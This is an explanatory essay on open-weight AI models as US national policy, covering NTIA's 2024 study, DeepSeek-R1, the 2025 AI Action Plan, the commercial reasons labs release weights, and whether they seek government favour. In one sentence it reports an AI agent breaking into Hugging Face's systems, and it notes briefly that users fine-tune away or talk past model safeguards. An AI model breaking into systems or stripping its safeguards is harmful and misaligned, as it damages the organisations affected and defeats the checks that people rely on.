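# Open-weight AI models as an instrument of national policy: why Western labs release them and how governments press on the choice

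## What is an open-weight model, and how did releasing one become a matter of national policy?

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and they determine how it responds. A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, typically has billions of them. Many developers of frontier models, the most capable at a given time, keep the weights to themselves and sell access, while others publish theirs, usually for free. Meta in the United States, Mistral in France, and DeepSeek and Alibaba in China have published weights. OpenAI, which had long sold closed models, released a family of open-weight models called gpt-oss in August 2025.

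Since 2025 the US government has treated open-weight releases as a way to compete with China, and Western companies have described their own releases the same way. The companies still decide what to publish, so much of the argument is about their motives, including whether they release models partly to win a government's favour, and about how governments can influence their decisions.

### Weights, licences and copies

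During training, the developer runs the model on an enormous number of examples (for a language model, trillions of fragments of text) and adjusts its weights, which are numbers, to bring the output closer to the desired one. The result is a set of files. The developer of a closed model keeps those files. Customers send questions through a website or an API (application programming interface), which lets one program query another, and receive answers without getting a copy of the model.

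Someone who downloads the files can do much more. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the US president on telecommunications and information policy, described the consequences in *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024). Users can fine-tune the model, which means training it a little further on their own data, for far less than it costs to build one. They can run it on their own machines, so a hospital or bank need not send its records to anyone. They can also fine-tune away safeguards, such as refusals to help with dangerous requests, and share the altered copy, probably without the developer ever knowing. People also get around closed models' refusals with cleverly worded prompts, but the company running the service can watch for that and respond.

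"Open source" is a stricter standard than "open weight", though many people use the terms interchangeably. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026), a study of AI in science, uses "open-weight" for any release whose parameters people can download, regardless of how the developer handles the training data, code or licence. In *AI openness* (2025), the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, divides a model into code, documentation and data, and counts the weights as data. A developer can open each part to a different degree. With the weights alone, a user can run and alter a model but cannot retrace how the developer made it. Open-source AI in the strict sense also requires the code and information about the training data. Companies often use the term loosely. When DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, it announced a "fully open-source model". The Open Source Initiative maintains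 a definition of open-source AI, and a participant in a thread on its forum, *DeepSeek-R1: does it conform to OSAID?*, pointed out that a standard software licence did not by itself meet that definition.

The licence sets the legal terms on which a developer releases a model's files. A permissive licence, such as MIT or Apache 2.0, allows almost any use, including modification and sale. Other licences forbid particular uses or limit who may pass the model on. According to the OECD, permissive terms encourage wide experimentation but offer fewer protections against misuse, while tighter terms can give a company more reason to invest in a model. NTIA adds that restrictions on behaviour are hard to enforce. One reason is that the model runs on somebody else's computer.

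Licences also affect distillation, the practice of training one model on the outputs of another. A developer asks a strong model many questions, collects the answers, and trains a second, usually smaller, model to answer in the same way. Because the method needs only outputs, developers can also use it on closed models, often against the wishes of the companies that sell them. Microsoft (2026), in an industry letter on open-weight models, defended distillation as a long-established and widely used technique, and asked lawmakers to deal separately with unlawful efforts to extract value from closed models.

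A developer who regrets a release can do very little about it. A hosting site such as Hugging Face can delete its copy, but everyone who has already downloaded the weights can go on sharing them. Mistral even published its Mixtral 8x7B model through BitTorrent, which lets users pass files directly to one another without any single party controlling the traffic. NTIA thought legal takedown requests might work somewhat better on very large models, since those tend to run in commercial data centres, but it concluded that nobody can feasibly reverse a release. A government that wants to keep a model's weights private therefore has to act before publication.

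### The Biden administration's study

On 30 October 2023, President Joe Biden issued Executive Order 14110, a long set of instructions to federal agencies on AI safety. Section 4.6 gave the Commerce Department 270 days to consult the public and recommend a policy on models with published weights. It cited both "substantial benefits to innovation" and "substantial security risks", such as the removal of safeguards, but imposed no restrictions (Federal Register, 2023). The department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) asked for comments in February 2024, received 332, and published its report on 30 July.

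The order limited the inquiry to "dual-use foundation models", meaning general-purpose models with at least tens of billions of parameters (here another word for weights) that could pose a serious security risk, for instance by making it much easier for non-experts to create biological weapons. NTIA found the size limit awkward almost immediately. Meta's Llama 3 8B, with about eight billion parameters, beat the company's older Llama 2 70B on several benchmarks but was too small to meet the definition.

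NTIA assessed marginal risk, meaning the harm that publishing a model's weights would add. It counted a risk only if open models made it worse than closed ones did, if it went beyond what people could already do with other technology such as a search engine, and if future releases would increase it beyond the level already created by the models in circulation. The evidence in 2024 was thin by that test. NTIA found that no existing model, open or closed, gave more help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons than a user could get from the internet, and noted that an attacker would also need materials, equipment and laboratory skill. It found the added risk from hacking unclear. The most concrete harm was sexual imagery of children and of adults who had not consented, which people were already producing with open models. But those models had far fewer than ten billion parameters, so a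 restriction on large models would not have covered them.

NTIA then compared three policies: the government could restrict the publication of weights, promote it, or watch and wait. Restriction would slow outside research, including safety research, and might drive talent and investment abroad. It would also achieve little if other countries kept publishing comparable models. Some commenters argued that the First Amendment protects the sharing of weights as speech. Promotion would encourage releases, but the government would give up some of its ability to understand and limit the risks. NTIA recommended monitoring, in which the government would collect evidence, compare it with thresholds fixed in advance, and act if a model crossed one.

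An appendix shows how this might work. If somebody with a specialised master's degree could use a language model to make a weapon from materials that a specialist supplier sells without legal restriction, officials should consider limiting either the model or the materials. To have time for such decisions, they would track what NTIA called the "policymaking runway", the time between a new capability's first appearance in a closed model and its arrival in an open one.

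NTIA admitted that, under this scheme, evidence of danger might appear only after developers had released the dangerous models, when it would be too late to restrict them. It also conceded that the government lacked the capacity to do the monitoring. Still, the advice not to restrict open weights prevailed to the end of Biden's term, and even his administration's January 2025 export rule on the weights of advanced models exempted published ones.

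The report's discussion of geopolitics matters most for what came next. NTIA feared that "countries of concern", the official phrase for rivals such as China, would use American open models instead of paying to train their own, and spend the savings on military or commercial uses. That would undercut US export limits on advanced chips, which were meant to make such models hard for those countries to build. But the agency also thought that if foreign developers could build on free American models, fewer of them would create or adopt competing ones, and the United States would have more say over how the world uses AI. It named South Korea, Taiwan, the Philippines, France and Poland as economies that supported open models and with which the United States could deepen cooperation. By mid-2024, then, a government agency had already listed national influence as one of many benefits of open models.

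Both the fear and the hope rested on the assumption that the United States led in AI. NTIA wrote that many American open models were more advanced than most closed models from other nations. Six months later, that lead was much less certain.

### DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025. On the same day, by coincidence, Donald Trump returned to office and, according to NIST's *Executive Order on Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, the government rescinded Biden's order.

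R1 is a reasoning model, one that writes out a long series of intermediate steps before it gives an answer. OpenAI had pioneered the type with o1, a closed model. DeepSeek's researchers explained in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) how they made theirs. They started from V3-Base, a language model that the company already had, and set it problems with checkable answers, chiefly in mathematics, programming and science. For each problem the model produced 16 attempts. A set of simple rules scored every attempt for a correct final answer and for the right format. Training then made the better attempts more likely and the worse ones less so, with each attempt judged against its own group: an attempt with reward $r_i$ received the score

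$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}$$

and the weights shifted in favour of attempts whose score was positive. In this stage the researchers supplied no worked solutions by humans at all. On the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school pupils, the model's accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over the course of training, and reached 86.7% when the researchers let it answer repeatedly and took the most common result.

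That first version, R1-Zero, gave answers that were hard to read and sometimes mixed Chinese with English within a single answer. For R1, the researchers added examples of readable reasoning, then alternated more rounds of the same trial and error with training on ordinary writing and human preferences. They also trained smaller models on R1's outputs, a process called distillation.

In its release note, DeepSeek rated R1 on a par with OpenAI's o1 in mathematics, code and reasoning, and offered it under the MIT licence. The company's previous model, V3, had carried a custom licence for its weights. DeepSeek told users that they could sell what they built with R1 and train other models on its outputs. It also published six distilled models and rated the larger ones level with OpenAI's o1-mini. DeepSeek charged $2.19 per million tokens (fragments of words) of output for using R1 through its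 own service.

R1 was also relevant to the chip controls. Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, note that DeepSeek relied on Nvidia's H800, a chip for the Chinese market that complied with earlier US restrictions. So a company working within American limits had matched a leading American product and then given the result away. American start-ups and researchers could now use a Chinese model, the reverse of NTIA's worry that Chinese developers would use American ones.

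Jin and colleagues trace openness in official Chinese policy documents from the "Internet Plus" strategy of 2015 to the 14th Five-Year Plan, which encouraged open-source communities and the sharing of software, hardware designs and data. They find that the documents tie openness to the growth of a domestic industry, common technical standards and self-reliance. Open models support self-reliance because China cannot count on access to foreign chips or AI services, and nobody abroad can switch off a model that runs on local machines.

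The same researchers looked for signs that American pressure strengthened the tendency. They counted forks, the copies programmers make of a software project to work on it, around major US policy events. Weekly forks of language-model projects with Chinese ties rose by 0.143 per project, against 0.012 for projects with American ties, and the gap was widest around the export controls. The timing fits the idea that containment pushed Chinese developers towards open models, but it doesn't show cause. Forking a project is also a far smaller step than publishing a frontier model.

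By July 2025 the American position in open models looked weak. Interconnect's *Five Interesting Things about the White House AI Action Plan*, a newsletter commentary, cites a ranking by the testing company Artificial Analysis in which the top four open models all came from Chinese laboratories. The number had been three a few weeks earlier, before the Beijing start-up Moonshot released Kimi K2. The newsletter called the situation an "open source AI deficit".

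### The AI Action Plan on open models

Within days of taking office, Trump ordered his advisers to draw up an AI action plan and review what agencies had done under Biden's order (Federal Register, 2025). The White House published *America's AI Action Plan* on 23 July 2025. Its introduction describes a race for "global dominance" in AI and states the aim of winning it. The first of the plan's three pillars includes a section headed "Encourage Open-Source and Open-Weight AI".

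AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), a plain-text copy in an online archive of AI policy, reproduces the passage under that heading in full. In it, the White House first lists practical benefits. Start-ups can use open models without depending on a closed provider, businesses and governments can apply them to data too sensitive to send outside, and academic researchers need access to weights and training data for rigorous experiments. The White House then argues that America needs "leading open models founded on American values" because such models could become global standards in some areas of business and in academic research, and adds that "for that reason, they also have geostrategic value." The decision to release remains "fundamentally up to the developer", and the government's role is to create a supportive environment.

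Much of this restates what NTIA had written a year before, including the hope that foreigners would build on American models, but the emphasis is different. NTIA had discussed national influence alongside a long account of risks and recommended monitoring. The White House made leadership in open models an aim, in a passage that mentions no risks. Its claim is fairly modest ("could become", "in some areas"), and it offered no evidence for it there.

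Even that much support surprised observers. Semafor's *Trump's AI plan calls for more open-sourcing despite China concerns* (2025) called it unexpected because some members of the administration thought that China was profiting from knowledge that Americans shared. *Trump's AI Action Plan seeks customers, not partners* (2025), a commentary from the British foreign-policy institute Chatham House, also described the move as a surprise, though not the motive behind it. Neither DeepSeek nor China appears in the plan's passage on open models, so the link between R1 and the plan is an inference, but a reasonable one given the rankings that month and the plan's overall focus on beating China.

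Five recommended actions follow, and they're less ambitious than the language that introduces them.

The White House's first aim was to improve the market for computing power. A start-up or university that needs many AI chips must often sign a long contract with one of the big cloud companies. The plan proposes spot and forward markets like those for commodities, where a buyer can pay the current price for immediate use or fix a price today for later delivery. Several federal bodies are to work with industry on this, but the passage specifies no funding for it.

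Two more actions concern the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), a programme that gives researchers access to computing, data and models. The National Science Foundation (NSF), the main federal funder of basic research outside medicine, started it as a pilot in January 2024 with 14 other agencies and 28 private partners. The White House asked technology companies to contribute more to the pilot and called for a "lean and sustainable" body to run it. NSF acted on the second request by inviting bids for an operations centre, citing the Action Plan as its reason. NJIT's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource*, a university notice of the competition, lists a single award of $35 million. NSF chose the San Diego Supercomputer Center in September 2026, and SDSC (2026) announced that it will run the centre with the Texas Advanced Computing Center. GovExec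 (2026) reports that the pilot had been due to expire in January and is now becoming permanent.

The White House also promised a new strategic plan for federal AI research, which would guide later spending but provide no funding itself. Finally, it told NTIA to bring interested parties together and encourage small and medium-sized businesses to adopt open models. The Open Source Initiative's *White House releases AI Action Plan, includes Open Source* (2025) observes that the same agency ran the public consultation under Biden, when it was weighing whether to restrict open models.

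None of the five is legally binding. The law firm McDermott Will & Schulte, in *White House releases "America's AI Action Plan"* (2025), describes the whole document as a set of nonbinding policy goals. The open-model passage also attaches no conditions to federal money, though the plan does so elsewhere. A few lines earlier, it recommends that the government buy only from developers of frontier language models who keep their systems free of "top-down ideological bias". The plan does not propose a similar preference for companies that publish weights.

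The largest sum that officials linked to the passage went to a project outside its list of actions. In August 2025 NSF committed $75 million and Nvidia $77 million to fund open models for science at the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit laboratory in Seattle. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, said that the partnership "puts the Action Plan to work". The announcement came three weeks after the plan, and grants of that size usually take longer to prepare, so the plan probably did more to publicize the project than to bring it about. The public money went to a non-profit that already published everything it made, and no frontier company was paid to open a model it would otherwise have kept closed.

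### Nathan Lambert's assessment

On the day the passage came out, Ai2 researcher Nathan Lambert went through it line by line in *The White House's plan for open models & AI research in the U.S.* (2025). He had a stake in the matter because he had helped write Ai2's submission to the White House and was campaigning for what he calls the American DeepSeek Project, an effort to build fully open American models near the frontier. He gave himself about 18 months to do it.

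Lambert approved of the plan's direction and thought the White House had made a clear case for more investment in open models, "and for the right reasons". He contrasted the plan with Biden's order, which by his account barely addressed open models except to include the largest in a general requirement for testing before release, and with NTIA's report, which was friendlier to them but had less power to set an agenda. Under the plan, a government testing centre is to examine Chinese models for censorship and Communist Party talking points. Lambert took some comfort from this, which he read as a sign that the administration had no immediate intention of banning them.

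He doubted that the government had the means to achieve this. The executive branch has few ways to spend money or make rules, he wrote, though its signals matter to the rest of government and to industry. If the models are to come from companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and the decision is left to them, the government can do little except stay out of their way. He thought those companies had little reason to release open models, because there is "not a lot of business value" in doing so. He expected that this might change as open models became more capable, so he welcomed the plan to encourage small businesses to use them. In the meantime, he wanted investment in organisations that would publish strong models without a conflicting commercial interest.

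He also doubted that NAIRR would produce such models. It gives many recipients modest amounts of computing, whereas training a strong model takes a large amount in one place. The operations centre that NSF later set up does little to change this. NSF says the centre coordinates the organisations that supply computing and runs the portal through which researchers apply. This is useful to people who study models but would not do much for anyone trying to train a rival to R1.

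The White House had treated open models as a way to spread national influence, because people in other countries who build on them adopt the standards, and perhaps the values, of the country that made them. It also left the decision to release them to private firms, since it claimed no power to order a release.

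## What does a lab gain or lose commercially by giving its weights away?

A company can have good business reasons to give a model away. If a release would have made money anyway, the wish to please a government may have had little to do with it. Lambert saw little business value in open models for companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. That is roughly right for a firm that mainly sells access to its own models, but a firm that earns its money from chips, cloud computing or advertising has different incentives.

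### Selling something else

Two products are complements if people use them together, so that when one gets cheaper they buy more of the other. A company that makes ink, for example, wants printers to be as cheap as possible and might even give them away. Business writers call this commoditizing a complement. AI models are a complement to AI chips, so a company that sells chips has the same reason to want models to be cheap or free.

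Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, is the clearest case. It has published many open models, including the Nemotron family of language models. Bill Wong, a research fellow at Info-Tech Research Group, told The Daily Upside that Nvidia was removing software costs for its customers, leaving them "more money for hardware". Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, told investors in August 2025 that open models were bringing large enterprises into AI because they want to build their own software, CIO Dive reported. An Nvidia conference brochure quotes the consultancy Bain: "Open ecosystems drive hardware adoption." In November 2026 Nvidia announced an agreement to buy Hugging Face, the main site for downloading open models, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), a summary of Nvidia's quarterly filing.

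Nvidia also presents its models as serving American or European interests, depending on the audience. On 1 December 2026, at a conference in Washington, it announced the next Nemotron generation as part of an effort to advance "U.S. technology leadership". Six weeks earlier, in *NVIDIA Open Models Advance Europe’s Sovereign Intelligence Across Industries*, Nvidia's Briski (2026) had offered European customers open models they could run on infrastructure they control. Nvidia has the same commercial interest in both places, since it can sell chips in each.

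A cloud company rents out computers, so it can earn money from running a model no matter who made it. Alibaba executives argue that their open Qwen models bring businesses to Alibaba's cloud, according to Gordon in *OpenAI’s open-source pivot shows how U.S. tech is trying to catch up*. Microsoft also has a cloud business, and it has another reason to like open models because it sells software. The analyst Ben Thompson points out in Stratechery's *Who’s Afraid of Chinese Models?* that the closed labs increasingly build their own applications, which threatens software companies. If those companies can get competitive models elsewhere, they may be able to keep their customers. Microsoft led the July 2026 industry letter in favour of open weights, and the programmer and blogger Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counts 235 signatories, including Nvidia and Amazon.

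Meta makes its money from advertising. A better model can improve its feeds, its ads and the assistants in its apps, and Meta loses few advertisers if other companies have the same model. *Open Sourcing GPTs* (Habibi, 2025), an economic study of why companies release language models, quotes Mark Zuckerberg's 2023 plan to build generative AI "into every single one of our products". Zuckerberg did not expect much revenue from Meta's Llama models in the near term. The same reasoning could apply to agents, programs that carry out tasks such as shopping on a user's behalf, because Meta already has the apps and the audience. But this reasoning has limits even for Meta, which withheld the weights of its Muse Spark model in April 2026.

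A free model also puts pressure on competitors' prices. *Openness in AI and downstream governance* (2025) cites the consultancy McKinsey's view that open weights have helped lower the cost of language models. In July 2026 the investor Tunguz calculated that the median open-weight model near the frontier cost about 15% less to use than OpenAI's GPT-5.2, and the cheapest about 90% less. Cheaper open models help any company that would otherwise have to buy access from a competitor.

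### Contributions, recruits and customers who need their own copy

Outsiders may improve a published model at no cost to its developer. Habibi matched publication records with activity on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and found that language-model researchers became significantly more active after Meta released the first Llama. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that people had published more than 150,000 modified versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on Hugging Face by August 2026. Most are probably of little use to Alibaba, and its rivals can copy the good ones just as easily.

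How much a developer gains from such work depends on how many products it can put the improvements into. Habibi's theoretical model predicts that a small firm with few products will prefer to sell access, because it needs the revenue and has little use for the improvements. A company that owned most of the possible applications wouldn't need outside help. Companies in between are the most likely to release, and Habibi argues that even the largest technology companies belong to this middle group, because language models have so many uses. In his data, big technology companies were 20% more likely than other for-profit developers to open a model, other things being equal.

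A strong open model also advertises its makers. Earlier research on open-source software, which Habibi reviews, describes companies using releases to demonstrate technical skill, and a lab can hope that researchers will notice and apply. The effect on hiring is plausible but hard to measure, since pay and access to computing also matter so much to them. In Interconnects' *Kimi K3* (2026), Lambert, who had left Ai2 by then, attributes a broader version of this motive to Chinese labs. He thinks they first published their models for practical reasons: they needed users, attention and feedback, above all from the San Francisco Bay Area.

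Some customers need to run a model on their own machines. Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026) lists cost, uncertainty about regulation and companies' wish for more control as sources of demand for open weights. Hugging Face needed such a model in July 2026, when an AI agent broke into its systems. According to Stratechery, safeguards on American closed models could not distinguish Hugging Face's security team from an attacker, so the team ran GLM 5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on its own computers to go through more than 17,000 logs.

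But a customer who downloads a model may never pay the developer anything. Nvidia can still sell that customer chips, while a lab that has only models to sell must charge for something else, such as technical support or a hosted version for customers who lack the hardware to run the model. That group can be large. The files of Moonshot's Kimi K3, the strongest open model when it came out in July 2026, take up 1.56 terabytes, more than most office computers can store, let alone run.

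### What a release costs

The most obvious loss is the fees. A Tech Policy Press commentary sympathetic to open models puts their share of AI use at about a third, but their share of the value captured at four percent. *Kimi* (2026), an analysis by the investment firm Wing VC, estimates that closed labs keep more than 80% of their API revenue as gross margin, after the direct cost of providing the service, while companies that serve open models keep 40 to 45%. If a market of $250 billion a year shifted from the first margin to the second, about $90 billion a year would move from the owners of models to the suppliers of computing. These are an investor's guesses, but they show why Nvidia and OpenAI might see a free model differently.

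Some of what remains goes to other hosts, since anyone with enough chips can sell access to an open model without having training costs to recover. Moonshot tried a mild remedy in its licence for Kimi K2, which required products with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue to display the name "Kimi K2" prominently (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*). That got the company credit but no money. Still, Moonshot may have lost less business to other hosts than one would think, because it could hardly have served many of their customers itself. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* reports that Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions three days after unveiling K3 because it had run out of computing capacity.

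Publishing weights also makes imitation easier. A rival can examine the model, train it further or distil it without a provider monitoring its use, although American labs say that Chinese companies distil their closed models anyway. Stratechery notes that Thinking Machines, an American start-up, relied on Chinese models to get the reinforcement learning for its own open model started. Ideas spread between labs too. Lambert traces one family of designs for handling long texts from academic work in late 2024 to models by Moonshot, Alibaba and Nvidia within about 18 months. Much of that spread happened through research papers, so a lab that wants to keep its methods to itself has to withhold more than the weights.

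Openness can even make it easier for a developer's customers to leave. Xu and colleagues analyse this with a two-period mathematical model. In the first period, a developer sets a fee and decides how much to publish, and a customer adapts the developer's AI model for an application. In the second, a competitor arrives and the customer may switch. Published tools and information make the first adaptation cheaper. The customer can reuse some of them with the competitor's model, but also gains experience that is useful only with the developer's model.

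The developer's best choice depends on how much that experience is worth. If it is worth little, the customer will leave anyway, so the developer opens the model fully to encourage use and charges a high fee while it can. If it is worth somewhat more, keeping the customer becomes worthwhile, so the developer publishes less to keep switching hard. If it is worth a lot, the developer cuts the fee to get the customer used to the model and can again publish more, though not everything. Because the developer charges a fee in every case, the analysis fits Alibaba, which publishes weights and sells hosting, better than a lab that gives a model away and sells nothing with it.

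### A worked example

Suppose, using invented numbers, that two companies own equally good models and each could earn a profit of $300 million next year by selling access. If either publishes its weights, other hosts will take most of the business, and its profit on access will fall by $250 million to $50 million. Both companies have already paid for training, so that cost doesn't affect the decision.

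One of the companies sells only access to its model. The other also sells $10 billion of chips a year, at a 75% gross margin. It expects a free model to attract new users, who will need hardware, and to raise its chip sales by 5%, or $500 million.

| Change in yearly profit after a release | Chip seller | Access seller |
|---|---|---|
| Access to the model | −$250 million | −$250 million |
| Extra chip sales | +$375 million | 0 |
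| Total | +$125 million | −$250 million |

In general, a release pays if

$$m \times g \times S > L$$

where $S$ is the company's sales of the complement, $g$ the fraction by which the release raises them, $m$ the profit margin on those sales, and $L$ the profit it gives up on access. Here the chip seller breaks even if its sales rise by 3.3%. The access seller has no $S$, so no amount of enthusiasm for its free model will make up the loss. If the access seller did publish, the extra chip sales would still happen, but the profit would go to the chip seller.

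A tiny increase in sales from Nvidia's main business would probably make up for giving Nemotron away. TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Reports Q3 2026 Earnings of $115.8 Billion* (2026) gives Nvidia's gross margin for the quarter as 74.8%. At that margin, 1% more revenue would add almost $870 million in gross profit for the quarter, probably far more than Nvidia could earn by charging for Nemotron.

The example assumes that the chip seller can make the extra chips. Thompson described a severe shortage of computing power in July 2026, and during a shortage new demand cannot raise sales much. The benefit then comes later or through higher prices. Nvidia seems to expect the demand to last. Its commitments to buy supplies rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in one quarter, according to secwatch.observer.

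### Leaders and followers

Whether a company gains from releasing its weights depends on its position in the race as well as what it sells. Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a former member of OpenAI's board, made this point at a conference in Singapore in July 2025, as reported in *China bets on robotics and an open-source approach* (Hult, 2025). A company in the lead has an "incredibly valuable asset", she said. It can sell access at a premium, so it has little reason to hand the model to its competitors. A follower cannot charge that premium, but by publishing its model it can at least show how advanced it is and, Toner said, "buy a lot of goodwill". She was talking about soft power, the appeal of a company or country to people abroad who use its technology, which is broader than favour with the company's own government.

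Habibi's data are consistent with her view. A developer was 10 to 11 percentage points less likely to release a new model's weights for every 10 points by which the model beat the best existing open model on a 100-point benchmark. This is a correlation from the early years of language models, and companies that were ahead may have had other reasons for caution, including safety. Still, the lead seems to matter even for companies with plenty of complements to sell. Google has a large cloud business and depends on advertising, yet Habibi found that it kept its flagship models closed and released smaller ones.

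Moonshot's release of Kimi K3 is harder to explain commercially. Wing VC reports that the model scored 57.1 on an index of model capability, third overall, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at 59.9 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 58.9. Moonshot should have been able to charge a good price for it, but published the weights anyway. The lab's lack of computing capacity explains some of this, and foreign buyers may pay less for a Chinese model than for an equally good American one. Alibaba's behaviour is even harder to explain by commercial motives. It had stopped publishing its best models earlier in 2026, then promised in July to release its new flagship. Thompson suspects that the promise was influenced by a speech President Xi Jinping had given in favour of open source days before.

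### Releasing the second-best model

A leader can also publish a model one tier below its best, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss while keeping its flagships closed. It gives up little profit if free alternatives of similar quality have already driven the price down. Suppose, with invented numbers again, that the access seller has an older model that earns only $20 million a year, so publishing it costs at most that much. If some of the developers who try it go on to buy the flagship, and the company makes $30 million on them, the release is profitable.

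Customers combine open and closed models. In an announcement of its Nemotron 3 models, Nvidia described developers who send the hardest reasoning to a closed frontier model and use cheaper open ones for other steps of the same job. The open model then competes only slightly with the closed flagship, and may even increase demand for it by making the whole system cheaper to run.

A company can misjudge how good to make its free model. Customers will settle for one that is too good, and nobody will use one that is too weak. Thompson also thinks the second tier is worth more to the leaders than it looks. They have had months to make each older model cheaper to run, so they should be able to sell it at a low price and still profit, but they lose that business if they give the model away.

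### Do open weights discourage investment?

Releasing open models can hurt the company that publishes them, and Dean Ball argues that it also reduces investment by everyone else at the frontier. Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, was OpenAI's head of strategic futures when he posted on X about Kimi K3 on 17 July 2026. In the post, which onusoz (2026) copied in full on a personal site, he called open-weight models "inherently decelerationist" (slowing AI progress) because they "deter further AI capex", or capital spending on chips and data centres. He thought that a world dominated by open models might end in "full AI communism", with the state providing AI as a public service because no business could profit from it.

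Ball had described part of the mechanism in June, in a passage that Willison (2026) quotes: a lab recovers its costs in the few months after a model's release, before competitors catch up and margins shrink. He was complaining about government delays, but strong open models that arrive sooner shorten the same window. Lambert estimated that K3 had cut open models' lag from 6–9 months to perhaps 3–5.

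Ball's employer, OpenAI, sells access to frontier models, so it stood to gain if people accepted the argument. The company's own position was softer. Its co-founder Greg Brockman told journalists that "having more models is a good thing", Fortune (2026) reported, and OpenAI later signed the industry letter.

Within a week, the International Center for Law and Economics, a research centre that studies regulation, published a reply, *Open Models, Closed Minds* (Stout, 2026). Stout first objects to the word "communism", because private companies and volunteers already supply open-source software, a public good in the economist's sense, without the state having to provide it. A free product also doesn't necessarily end investment. Linux, a free operating system that does much of what Windows does, became the foundation of Android and of much of the cloud industry, and profits moved to other products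 built on top of it.

Stout then argues that free models are little threat if customers keep paying for the best ones, and that customers who switch have decided the best models aren't worth the extra price, which is ordinary competition. In his view, Ball cannot hold both that the frontier is valuable and that open models will eliminate the investment needed to reach it.

The dilemma is weaker than it looks, because customers can value a better model highly and still wait three months for a free one that is almost as good. The lab that paid for the advance then fails to recover its costs, even though customers wanted the result. This is the usual argument for patents. The comparison with Linux doesn't settle the matter either, because programmers improved Linux in small steps over decades, while a frontier lab has to spend a great deal before it knows whether a model will sell.

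Lambert accepts Ball's mechanism but disagrees that it is bad. He writes that open models cut closed labs' margins, which leaves those labs less profit to reinvest and makes it harder for them to raise money. He still expects OpenAI and Anthropic to remain among the most valuable companies in the world. He welcomes somewhat slower progress at the frontier because it spreads power more widely and gives society more time to deal with new capabilities.

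Thompson doubts the squeeze will be so severe. Downloading a model saves the cost of developing it, but somebody still has to pay for the computers that run it, and the leading labs probably run theirs most efficiently. In a commodity market, the price settles near the costs of the least efficient supplier that buyers still need. If that supplier breaks even at $20 a unit, a competitor who can produce for $10 makes $10 on each. The labs could therefore charge less than they do now and still profit from much larger sales.

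The market evidence is mixed. On OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, the American labs' share of use fell from about 70% to about 30% in the year before K3, according to Wing VC. Developers who use such a service can switch models easily, so other customers would probably leave less readily. Meanwhile, spending on computing kept rising. Nvidia's revenue in the quarter that ended in October 2026 was 103% higher than a year before. But companies had ordered many of the chips behind that revenue before K3 came out, and hosts of open models need chips too.

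## Do labs release open models to win government goodwill?

OpenAI and Meta have both said that their open models help the United States compete with China. The goodwill argument is that labs publish weights partly because they expect the government to treat them better for it. These statements aren't enough to establish that motive, since a company that releases a model for commercial reasons loses nothing by also saying that it helps the country.

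### A prediction and its grade

The investor Nathan Benaich predicted on 9 October 2025 that within a year a major AI lab would go back to "open-sourcing frontier models to win over the current US administration". The prediction appeared in *State of AI Report 2025*, his annual survey of the industry.

His team's companion essay, the State of AI Report's *Open Models Are Now Geopolitics*, defined what would make the prediction correct. A major frontier lab had to release an open-weight model at or near the frontier, or commit to doing so, and explicitly present the decision as a matter of American competitiveness, access to policymakers or national AI strategy. A routine research release would not count. Nor would gpt-oss, because OpenAI had released it two months before the prediction and it was "a tier below the frontier".

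These criteria cover what a lab says and how good its model is, but the prediction was about the lab's motives. A lab could meet the criteria while thinking only of its customers, or fail them because it traded a release for a favour and never said so in public.

A year later, the State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) judged the prediction correct. It cited Poolside, a start-up that makes coding models, which had published the weights of two models called Laguna; Nvidia, which had released Nemotron 3 Ultra; and Reflection AI, a young American lab that had committed to open weights. It added that major labs had backed the campaign for American open-weight models.

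That grade was generous given the evidence cited. In *The State of AI Report 2026* (2026), Benaich describes the frontier as a race between Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, but none of his team's three examples comes from those companies. Backing a campaign for open weights also commits a company to much less than publishing them does. The team gave no evidence of what Poolside, Nvidia or Reflection hoped to get from the administration. It also left out Meta, a much better example by the team's own criteria. Two months earlier, Meta had promised to open its most advanced model and, on the same day, had published an essay full of advice to Washington.

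### Separating political motives from commercial ones

To state the argument more exactly, add a term to the earlier comparison of gains and losses. Let $L$ again be the profit that a lab gives up by publishing a model, $B$ its commercial gain from the release, and $G$ the value it places on the government's favour. The lab publishes if

$$B + G > L$$

and the government's favour changes the decision only if

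$$B < L < B + G$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a release would cost a lab $100 million in lost fees and bring in $80 million of other business. The lab would publish only if it thought the favour it would gain in Washington was worth more than the $20 million difference, say $30 million. If the other business were worth $120 million, the lab would publish even without the favour. If the lost fees were $500 million, $30 million of favour would be too little to change the decision. Even when favour doesn't affect whether a lab publishes, it might affect details such as the date or the licence.

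Outsiders don't know these quantities, and the labs may not know them very precisely either, so the evidence is indirect.

The timing of a release can help show whether a lab wanted government goodwill if the lab changed course soon after the government did, or committed itself before anyone knew what the government wanted. Timing helps less when something else happened at the same time. For example, DeepSeek's R1 competed with American labs' models and also worried American officials, so a lab that released an open model a few months later could have been responding to the competition or to the officials' concerns.

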